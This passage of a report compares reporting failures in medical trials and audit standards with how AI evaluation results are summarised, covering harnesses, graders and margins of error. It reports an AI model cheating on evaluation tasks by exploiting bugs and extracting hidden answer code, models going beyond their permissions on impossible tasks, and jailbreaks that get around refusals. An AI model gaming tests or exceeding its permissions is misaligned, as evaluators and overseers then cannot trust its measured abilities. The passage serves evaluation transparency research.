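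The study reports also had gaps. They gave complete figures on quality of life only 57% of the time. The oldest, finished between 1989 and 1994, were complete on 39% of outcomes, compared with 92% for those finished in the next five years. The older group contains only 14 trials, but part of the increase is probably explained by a 1995 agreement between regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States on a common structure for study reports.

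### Study 329

The paroxetine trial shows how a summary can lose information at several successive layers. SmithKline Beecham (now part of GlaxoSmithKline, or GSK) compared paroxetine with imipramine, an older antidepressant, and with a placebo over eight weeks. The 2001 journal article presented paroxetine as safe and effective for teenagers. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK maintained that the article reflected the investigators' honestly held views and was not false or misleading.

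The trial's protocol, which the company wrote before the trial began, named two main measures of success: the change in patients' scores on a standard depression scale and the proportion of patients who improved by a set amount. Le Noury and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6 points. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The significant results in the article came from four measures that were not in the protocol. According to the study report, these measures came from an analysis plan that the company drew up about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

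The article understated harms too. The reanalysis took the doctors' own descriptions of side effects from the study report's appendix, sorted them again and counted them all:

| | Journal article | Study report's tables | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects and other adverse events, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Side effects and other adverse events, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
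| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior, placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, since the reanalysis also included the period when patients came off the drugs. But how the company and the article's writers sorted the events mattered a great deal. The company used its own coding dictionary and coded most suicidal behavior as "emotional lability". The article then left out every kind of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients.

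The article also put psychiatric events under "nervous system", together with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. The paroxetine group had 115 events in this combined category and the placebo group had 65, a difference that a reader might not find alarming. Without the headaches and dizziness, the counts were 61 and 15. Even if every number in the article was correct, a reader could not have seen that the paroxetine group had about four times as many of the more worrying events.

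Le Noury and colleagues could inspect the patients' forms only through a slow remote connection, so they chose 93 of the 275, covering patients who had dropped out or become suicidal. The forms for the paroxetine patients among them recorded 159 adverse events, but the study report listed only 136 of these. Twelve of the 23 missing events were psychiatric. These were not typical patients, so the 14% shortfall may not hold for the whole trial. At least 1,000 pages of the forms were also missing, with no apparent pattern.

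Most of the difference between the article and the reanalysis came from how they sorted and counted events that were already in the study report. Someone with the report's appendices could have found most of the problem without seeing a form. A developer who sorts AI transcripts into broad categories can hide serious behavior in the same way, even if the underlying data are accurate.

The reanalysis also involved judgment. Le Noury and colleagues accept that different decisions about three of the patients, or about the period after treatment, would change the figures for suicidal behavior. They ran no statistical tests on the harms. They disclose that two of the team had worked for the other side in litigation over the drug, one as an expert witness and the other as a paid analyst for a law firm. But they published their data and code, so readers can check their decisions, which readers of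 the 2001 article could not do.

### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, partly because they expected it to keep people out of the hospital. That expectation drew on a 2003 article that pooled ten company trials and reported 59% fewer hospital admissions. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in journals. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on that article in its own 2006 review. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the reviewers had not been able to check most of the trials it pooled.

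The manufacturer, Roche, released the full study reports in 2013 after a long public dispute. For their 2014 review, the Cochrane team used study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. They analyzed 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3 days. The team found no significant reduction in hospital admissions, but more nausea and vomiting.

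The study reports also showed how pneumonia was diagnosed in some of the trials. Tamiflu appeared to prevent it, but the diagnoses were mostly unconfirmed reports from patients or doctors. In the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the reduction was not significant. Someone who read only "fewer cases of pneumonia" in an abstract would not have known about either problem.

Researchers still disagreed after fuller records became available. In 2015 a team funded by Roche through a foundation analyzed data on individual patients and did find fewer hospital admissions with the drug. It focused on people with laboratory-confirmed flu, while the Cochrane team counted everyone who had entered the trials, because doctors prescribe the drug before they know who has flu. Doctors can at least see why the two teams disagree, whereas in 2006 they had to take the pooled article's result on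 trust.

### Registration, checklists and release

Medicine's main defense against missing trials is registration. Before the first patient enrolls, researchers state in a public registry what they will test, on how many people, and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Readers can later notice if a trial was never published or its main outcome changed. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it until leading medical editors announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Registrations then rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law required researchers to register many trials and post results.

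Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study to see whether reporting had improved. They examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) were published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's, compared with 11% of the older trials by the update's count. Published effect sizes were still too high, at 0.29 against 0.24 in the FDA's data, but the excess had fallen from 32% to about 21%. The excess disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

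It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from registration. The newer group is small, and five of its six unpublished trials concerned a single drug. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part but concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway. Enforcement of the 2007 law has been weak, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

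Two of the newer trials, both of desvenlafaxine, show why the abstract matters. The FDA judged both negative. One article reported them together, pooling their results and handling dropouts with a method other than the trials' main one. The abstract gave the pooled result, which was statistically significant. The separate results, which were not significant, began on the fifth page of the results section, and readers could not have learned them from the abstract.

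Checklists deal with this second kind of loss, in which a trial is published but its summary omits or buries something. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current edition, which has 30 items. Researchers must report details including how they assigned patients to groups, what the main outcome was, and what they changed after the trial began. Under a new section on open science, they must also say where readers can find the registration, the protocol, the analysis plan and the data.

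CONSORT also asks for a diagram that follows the participants from enrollment to analysis and shows how many left each group and why. An equivalent for an AI evaluation would account for every run, including the crashed ones that, as Masters and colleagues found, headline scores leave unmentioned. (Researchers have written checklists for AI evaluations too, some of them modeled on the medical ones.)

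A shorter CONSORT checklist, first published in 2008, covers abstracts. Under it, an abstract should include the number of patients in each group, the result for the main outcome with its margin of error, important harms, the registration number and the source of funding. An abstract that followed the checklist could not report a favorable secondary result and omit the main one. The registration number would also show readers where to look for more information about the trial.

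Checklists have improved reporting, but less than their supporters might have hoped. A 2012 Cochrane review combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 items, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. Most of the evaluations had weak designs, and journals that endorse a checklist may be more careful to begin with.

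In the same year, Sally Hopewell and colleagues published better evidence, a study of 955 abstracts from five leading journals. Editors at two of the journals actively enforced the checklist for abstracts. Abstracts in those two journals came to include an average of 5.4 of the nine items the researchers tracked, about 50% more than earlier trends predicted. Abstracts in the other three did not improve in this way. Even with enforcement, the average abstract lacked more than a third of the items. Hopewell helped to write the checklist, so she had an interest in the result.

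A journal's endorsement of CONSORT also does little to stop researchers from switching outcomes. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading journals, all of them endorsers, against the trials' registry entries or protocols. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes per trial. The team sent 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. Registration allowed anyone to detect the switches, but the editors and reviewers apparently either did not check for them or did not object.

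The most direct remedy is to release the study reports. Wieseler and colleagues called for this in 2013, including for older drugs, which patients would keep taking for years. The European Medicines Agency began publishing reports on newly approved drugs in 2016, with personal and commercially confidential details removed. It stopped publishing most of them in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in 2023. Researchers still have to work around gaps in older reporting. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used only figures that could be checked against a source, partly because reanalyses had found serious reporting problems in influential trials.

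### When an auditor vouches for a shorter version

Medicine has no one whose job is to certify that an abstract matches its trial, but in accounting, auditors have a similar role. A large company's annual financial statements come with many pages of notes, and some companies also issue a shortened version. An auditor who gives an opinion on the shortened version follows *ISA 810 (Revised), Engagements to Report on Summary Financial Statements* (2016), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards for use around the world.

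Only the auditor of the full financial statements may certify a summary of them. The procedures for checking a summary are fairly light and would not give enough evidence to an outsider who had never examined the accounts. The auditor gives one opinion on whether the full statements are sound and a later one on whether the summary matches them. A firm that checked only the summary against the statements could certify an accurate summary of false accounts.

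Before accepting the work, the auditor must get the company's management to agree to take responsibility for preparing the summary. Management must also agree to make the full statements available to the summary's intended readers "without undue difficulty", unless the law exempts it from doing so. Finally, it must agree to include the auditor's report wherever it publishes the summary and mentions that the auditor has reported on it. If management will not agree, the auditor must refuse the work unless the law requires the auditor to accept it.

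The auditor must also find the criteria for the summary acceptable, meaning the rules by which management decided what to include. Sometimes a law or a standard-setting body provides them. Otherwise management may write its own, though the IAASB warns that the risk of a misleading summary is then higher. Acceptable criteria lead to a summary that:

- makes clear that it is a summary, and of which statements;
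- tells readers where to get the full statements, or which law excuses the company from providing them;
- discloses the criteria;
- agrees with the full statements or can be recalculated from them;
- contains the necessary information, at a suitable level of detail for its purpose, so that it does not mislead.

Checking whether the figures can be recalculated is mostly mechanical, but deciding how much detail to include takes judgment. The Opus 5.5 system card gives a one-sentence verdict on cyber tests, which anyone could confirm from the scores in the card. Whether one sentence is detailed enough depends on the reader's purpose. It may be enough for a journalist who wants to know the general direction of progress, but an insurer would need to know the size of the gaps.

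If the summary passes, the auditor describes it as either "consistent, in all material respects, with" the full statements or "a fair summary of" them, in accordance with the stated criteria. If it fails and management will not correct it, the auditor must give an adverse opinion, stating that the summary is not consistent or not fair. The standard provides no milder opinion for a summary that is mostly right.

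If the auditor had reservations about part of the full accounts, or saw serious doubt about whether the company could stay in business, the report on the summary must mention and describe this. If the auditor rejected the full accounts or could not reach an opinion on them, the report must explain that an opinion on the summary would be inappropriate. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from publishing a neat score without the evaluators' doubts about the test. Summary accounts are also presumed to include the previous year's figures if the full statements do, which makes it harder to drop an embarrassing comparison.

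Even an auditor's favorable report on a summary must warn readers that the summary lacks some of the required disclosures and that reading it "is not a substitute for reading the audited financial statements". In this report's terms, accountants treat the summary as a reading aid even after an auditor has checked it. Their confidence in it depends on whether readers can get the full version, except where a law sets out what the summary must contain instead.

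### One examination, two reports

Accountants do have a format for readers who cannot see the details. Companies that store or process other firms' data, such as cloud providers, often hire an auditor to examine their security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. The same examination can support a long report for customers, called a SOC 2, and a short one for everyone else, called a SOC 3. (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls.)

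A SOC 2 report contains the auditor's opinion, a statement by management and a detailed description of the system. In the fuller Type 2 version, the auditor also tests whether the company's safeguards worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists each test with its result. The report is for customers, business partners and regulators who know enough to interpret it, and companies usually ask recipients to sign a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report gives the public the opinion, management's statement and a brief outline of the system, without the tests or their results.

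Suppose a cloud provider promises to cancel the accounts of departing employees within a day. The auditor checks 25 departures and finds that two people kept their access for a week. If other safeguards covered the risk, the auditor may still give a favorable opinion. A hospital that reads the SOC 2 report will see the two failures and can ask about them, but a member of the public who reads the SOC 3 report will see only that the provider met the criteria.

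A SOC 3 reader learns less than a SOC 2 reader but can still rely on the opinion to some extent, because the criteria are public, the auditor has done the full set of tests, and customers with much to lose can read the detailed results and complain. A short public verdict on an AI model would deserve similar trust only if those conditions held. If only the developer and the reviewer saw the detailed version, the public would be relying on the reviewer alone, and on whatever level of assurance the reviewer had agreed to provide.

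A provider can get a favorable SOC 3 report on security without asking the auditor to examine privacy. Readers who know the criteria will notice the omission, because the categories are the same for every company. AI developers have no such common list, so readers are less able to notice when a developer has skipped a subject.

### What would have to exist first

Registration and CONSORT depend on a protocol that researchers fix before they see the results. Le Noury and colleagues could tell that four measures in Study 329 were added later only because the company had written down its original ones. In that trial, the protection extended only to what the protocol specified. The reanalysis found no discrepancy with the data in the study report on the specified measures of depression, but the counts of side effects, for which the protocol specified no coding dictionary, diverged widely.

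AI evaluators could decide in advance on the main measure, the rule for counting failed runs, the categories for harmful behavior and the result that would cross a safety threshold. They can't decide everything beforehand, because they often have to try several prompts and tools before they know what a model can do, and a harness may need repairs halfway through. They could report anything they added later as exploratory, as Le Noury and colleagues would treat late additions to a trial.

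Registration would probably protect readers less in AI than it does in medicine. A medical trial needs hospitals, patients and months or years, so a company can't easily run one in secret and register it afterwards, whereas an AI developer can run many evaluations overnight and register the one that went well. An AI registry would therefore need a further safeguard, such as an outside party who holds the test questions until the developer has registered its plan. Nobody could currently repeat the 2008 antidepressant study for AI, because that would take a full list of the tests that developers ran, including those they never reported.

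The accounting approach depends on shared rules about what counts as revenue or debt. Because the full statements already follow those rules, an auditor can recalculate a summary figure. AI evaluators have no such rules for scoring, and the rescoring by Masters and colleagues showed how much the results depend on them. Two honest people could summarize the same transcripts and publish different numbers, and a reviewer would have no common standard for choosing between them.

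Developers can adopt part of the accounting approach before such rules exist. ISA 810 lets management write its own criteria if it discloses them and the auditor finds them acceptable. A developer could publish its rules for scoring and selecting results, and a reviewer who had examined the runs could check the summary against those rules. Readers would then know that the developer had followed its own rules, but they would still have trouble comparing its scores with those of a competitor that used different rules.

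## What a summary of an AI evaluation has to contain

AI evaluators have no shared rules for scoring, but several groups have listed what a summary should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets the most demanding standard, with 28 criteria, and cites CONSORT as a precedent. McCaslin and colleagues revised the criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and nonprofits. The criteria apply to tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though McCaslin and colleagues expect many to suit other subjects.

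Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short card to hold all of one model's results. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used a similar name for something quite different, a public database that collects scores from many sources and flags what each one leaves out. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives general principles for anyone who tests models. (ISED is Canada's industry department.)

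The lists differ over how much is enough. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report inadequate for independent scrutiny if it misses even one criterion. They also count only what is in the report itself, so a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. Ghosh and colleagues accept incomplete records and give no grades, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they had to fill in by hand. ISED wants the amount of detail to depend on how much harm the system could do. Dhar and colleagues add a procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team and a published timetable for replies.

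Most of the requirements on the lists concern ten things, from the claim under test to the result that would have changed the developer's mind. If a summary omits one, readers can make a predictable mistake.

### The claim, the model and the questions

A summary has to include the claim that the evaluation was meant to test and the score that would have settled it, because a score means little to readers without them. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill. A higher score is much weaker evidence that the model has that skill, because picking an answer from a list is easier than helping with a real experiment. A reader who saw only "65%" might conclude that the model was dangerous, when the developer knew only that it needed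 more testing. The developer should also state whether it chose the 60% threshold before seeing the result.

The claim also depends on how people will use the model. ISED distinguishes tests of a single attempt from tests in which someone rewords the same request hundreds of times, as an attacker might. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 wordings will get at least one answer about 63% of the time. A reader who doesn't know that the 99% refers to single attempts may think such an attacker would almost always fail.

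The summary should name the exact version of the model, state whether customers will get that version, and list the safeguards that were on during the test. Without these details, a reader can mistake a model's refusals for a lack of ability. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will do badly on a test of pathogen knowledge, but it may answer them all once someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. Testing the model with its safeguards off doesn't entirely solve the problem. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored better on two tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also reduced its abilities. They recommend testing both versions.

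OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, has a comparison that is hard to interpret because the two models may have been tested under different conditions. OpenAI tested whether models facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in 0% of cases. It is unclear from OpenAI's sentence whether Astra's safeguards were off too. If they were on, they might account for some of the improvement.

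Readers also need to know how many questions the test had, whether the model answered all of them, and in what form. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably hit a ceiling. OpenAI did state which format it used, and its report came out before the recommendation, but few readers would have known that the format could hide a nine-point gap.

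Readers can learn more from a sample question than from a paragraph of description. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning, or whether a vague answer would pass. A high score on factual recall would be much less worrying than a high score on detailed planning.

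One good reason for developers not to print the questions is that a realistic question about weapons, with a model answer, may help someone who wants to build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, leaving the structure of the question visible, and noting how hard it is compared with the rest. If even that would reveal too much, the developer can share the details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about them. The developer then loses no credit for the omission. ISED recommends describing how the testers made and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless made-up examples.

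The other reason is that published questions end up in training data, and the test then measures memory. ISED thinks evaluators may need to withhold much of a test, because developers can use the published part to generate similar questions for training. A much better score on the published part than on the withheld part then suggests that the model has seen the published questions. Reed and colleagues argue that printing one question carries far less risk than printing them all. This seems right, but readers must then trust the developer to choose a typical one.

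### One model, two harnesses

The summary should describe the harness, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the limits on time or tokens. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for some of the actual prompts. A reader who lacks these details may treat a score as a fixed property of the model, when it depends on both the model and the test setup.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can change a score. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out as it plays. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses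 long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Both scores are accurate, and neither is obviously the right one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for the more generous setup. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six when it could keep its reasoning. The 99.9% is relevant to someone who plans to use Astra with those settings, but comparing Astra with another model requires scores from the same harness.

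The comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. TNW, which admits that its own launch coverage repeated it, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge improvement on Sol but well short of perfect. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* discloses the difference in a note that defines both harnesses. But OpenAI announced the 99.9% in a sentence that did not name the harness, so a reader who saw the number there had no reason to look for a second score.

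Some developers may withhold elicitation details that are commercially valuable or would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues again allow them to show these details to an outside body instead of publishing them. That doesn't excuse omitting the name of the harness, which would have taken two words in Astra's case.

### Three ways to count a cheat

A reader needs to know how many runs the testers made, how many they threw out, and how they scored the doubtful ones. Otherwise the reader will assume that every run counted and that "success" meant doing the task. The results of METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol show what can depend on these assumptions (METR, 2026).

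METR measures a model's time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a time horizon is not how long the model can keep working. It is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol often cheated on the software tasks it uses for this, meaning that the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task forbade. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

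| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three treatments are flawed. Counting a cheat as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been blocked. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

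A summary with only one of these numbers would have misled its readers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR published all three estimates and said it did not consider any of them robust. It also warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating depends partly on the test setup.

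McCaslin and colleagues require developers to flag any scoring detail that could meaningfully change the result, which would cover a case like this. A more specific rule would be easier to enforce. It could require developers to account for every run, as CONSORT requires trials to account for every patient, and to report how many runs they judged to be cheating and the score under each reasonable way of counting those runs.

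### Graders, experts and margins of error

If people graded the answers, the summary should give their number and qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed with each other. If another model did the grading, the summary should give its name, its instructions and the results of any comparison with human graders. Without these details, readers may mistake a grader's habits for the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognize models from their own family and score them more generously. Graders can also be too strict, for example by rejecting a correct answer because it uses different units.

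A summary needs to report more than the percentage of answers on which graders agree, because some agreement happens by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of answers at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, because both would pass an answer 81% of the time and both would fail it 1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that McCaslin and colleagues suggest, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the graders actually agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5, meaning they reached only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

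A human baseline tells readers what a score means in practice. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. A reader would have seen steady progress and had no idea whether the result was cause for concern. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

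If the experts in the baseline were hurried, unpaid or working outside their specialty, the model can look superhuman when it isn't. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want to know how testers recruited and motivated the experts, how long the experts had, and what tools they could use.

The objection about cost is strongest for human baselines. In one of the invented examples that accompany the criteria, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which comes to as much as $24,000 before bonuses. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer without a human baseline to explain why it has none and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. Comparing the model only with other models is cheaper, but they warn that each generation can then look like a small step from the last while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous. Most of the other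 criteria add little cost, because the developer only has to write down what it has already done, often in a few sentences.

Every score also needs a margin of error, because without one readers may rank models on differences that are due to chance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from similar sets of questions, runs from 74% to 89%. If a second model scores 87%, the two intervals overlap, and there may be no good reason to think it is better. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions. A developer that tested both models on the same questions could also compare them question by question, which can reveal smaller differences than comparing the two intervals can.

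Confidence intervals cover only some kinds of uncertainty. METR's usual method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, but treating cheating differently gave estimates well above 40. The interval reflected the limited data under one rule for counting cheating, but not the doubt about which rule to use. A reader who saw just the estimate and its interval might have thought the interval covered all the uncertainty.

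### Missing tests and fixed conclusions

Readers may assume the published results are a fair sample of all the tests, as doctors could with the published antidepressant trials. Suppose a developer tries ten setups, each with a true score of 83%, on a 100-question test and publishes only the best result. If the scores vary independently, the published score will average about 89%. On a test of dangerous skills, a developer that wanted to look safe could publish the lowest score, which would average about 77%.

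The lists only partly address this. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results under other test conditions or state that they didn't try any, and to describe other important evidence behind their conclusions. But they score each published test separately, so a developer that left out a test with embarrassing results might lose few points or none. Ghosh and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a registered plan, but that field is empty for every benchmark.

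A fixed form helps a little, because readers can see what is missing. Dhar and colleagues filled in their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They listed 11 results for its abilities but entered "N.A" as the scoring metric for six of them. The sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments contained only "N.A".

Finally, a summary has to state what result would have changed the developer's decision. Without this, a reader may believe that the conclusion depended on the tests when the developer would have reached it regardless. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would have led to a higher risk rating and whether they told anyone outside the company beforehand. In their hypothetical example, the rating rises if the model meets any three of five conditions, such as beating the average expert on at least two tests. They also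 ask how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone on the team disagreed.

Developers can reasonably object that they weigh many kinds of evidence and can't reduce the decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would signal much higher risk, which the developer could later revise with an explanation. METR's conclusion about Sol shows why readers need this. A reader could wrongly assume that the time horizon settled whether Sol had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR did not believe that it had, but based that view on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

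ISED would also have evaluators declare any conflict of interest. METR opened its post by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it.

### How complete published summaries are

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM criteria. They chose these reports, all from that spring, because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts worked independently and wrote down their reasons. The full team of three then settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and invited the companies to comment. A criterion earned one point if the report met it in full and half a point if the report met only the minimum requirement.

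Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no more than 23 can apply to any one test. Across all their tests, the three reports together met 16 of the 23 at least partly, including 8 fully. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have overturned its conclusion. For any single test, Claude Opus 4's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria, even partly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's met at most 5 of 19. By McCaslin and colleagues' rule, none of the three reports gave enough information for independent scrutiny.

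These results come from only three documents, which are now well over a year old. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they found that many gaps would be easy to fill because one company had already published the kind of detail that another left out. For example, Gemini's report gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while the other two reports gave human scores for theirs but no intervals.

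Ghosh and colleagues took a much broader and shallower approach. They collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, and had a program check which details came with each score. (Their abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the body gives 101,955 and 12.) They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%. Every result for agents lacked the test plan and the limits on the run.

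In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely compare two accounts. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

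The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Ghosh and colleagues looked for. That figure probably understates how much is reported, because the database had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and a detail on page 80 of a system card counts as missing if nobody has entered it. Still, a reader who must search several documents for a setting may be little better off than one who can't find it anywhere. Reed and colleagues, who read their three reports closely, also found that elicitation was among the weakest areas, so the gap is less likely to be just a product of how the database works.

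Neither count shows how often an omission changed a reader's conclusion. An unreported temperature setting might make no practical difference, whereas an unreported harness can change a score by 37 points, yet each counts as one gap. Developers could also start treating completeness scores as a target. ISED warns that rigid templates may encourage gaming, and McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent it by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. But these questions assess only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a worthless test.

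### Length and layers

Following all of this advice would make developers' documents even longer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or about two hours of reading. Even at that length, a card can lack a detail the reader needs, and the models were still not easy to compare. Companies often ran different tests, and when they ran the same one, they might use different tools, subsets of tasks or levels of reasoning effort.

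Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card. In the resulting collection, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the card for GPT-6 Astra gives its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9 but omits the harness that explains the score. A card this small has room to name the harness, if its author realizes that it matters more than, say, a sentence about the model's general strengths.

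Layered reports are one way to deal with length. A short layer gives the main result and its most important caveat, and readers who want more can open a longer one. Ghosh and colleagues' database shows the same records in a summary mode for officials and a research mode for specialists. When settings are missing, the research mode lists them by name, while the summary mode displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Readers can also trace each score to the part of the benchmark it came from and the scoring rule that produced it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH can be traced to a particular set of 500 problems rather than the whole benchmark.

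The people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed liked the design, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, and a systematic test of how well people use the site is still to come. Nobody has shown that readers of the summary mode reach the same conclusions as readers of the research mode, and a summary would have to meet that standard before anyone relied on it alone.

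Someone also has to decide which caveat belongs at the top. In the summary mode, each benchmark has a note with one "main caveat". The note covers the whole benchmark, so readers can't learn from it that one particular model cheated. The database adds separate warnings when scores for the same model disagree, but 98.2% of the time there is no score from a second party to compare. People who quote a number from the site in a headline or a sales presentation may also leave out the caveat.

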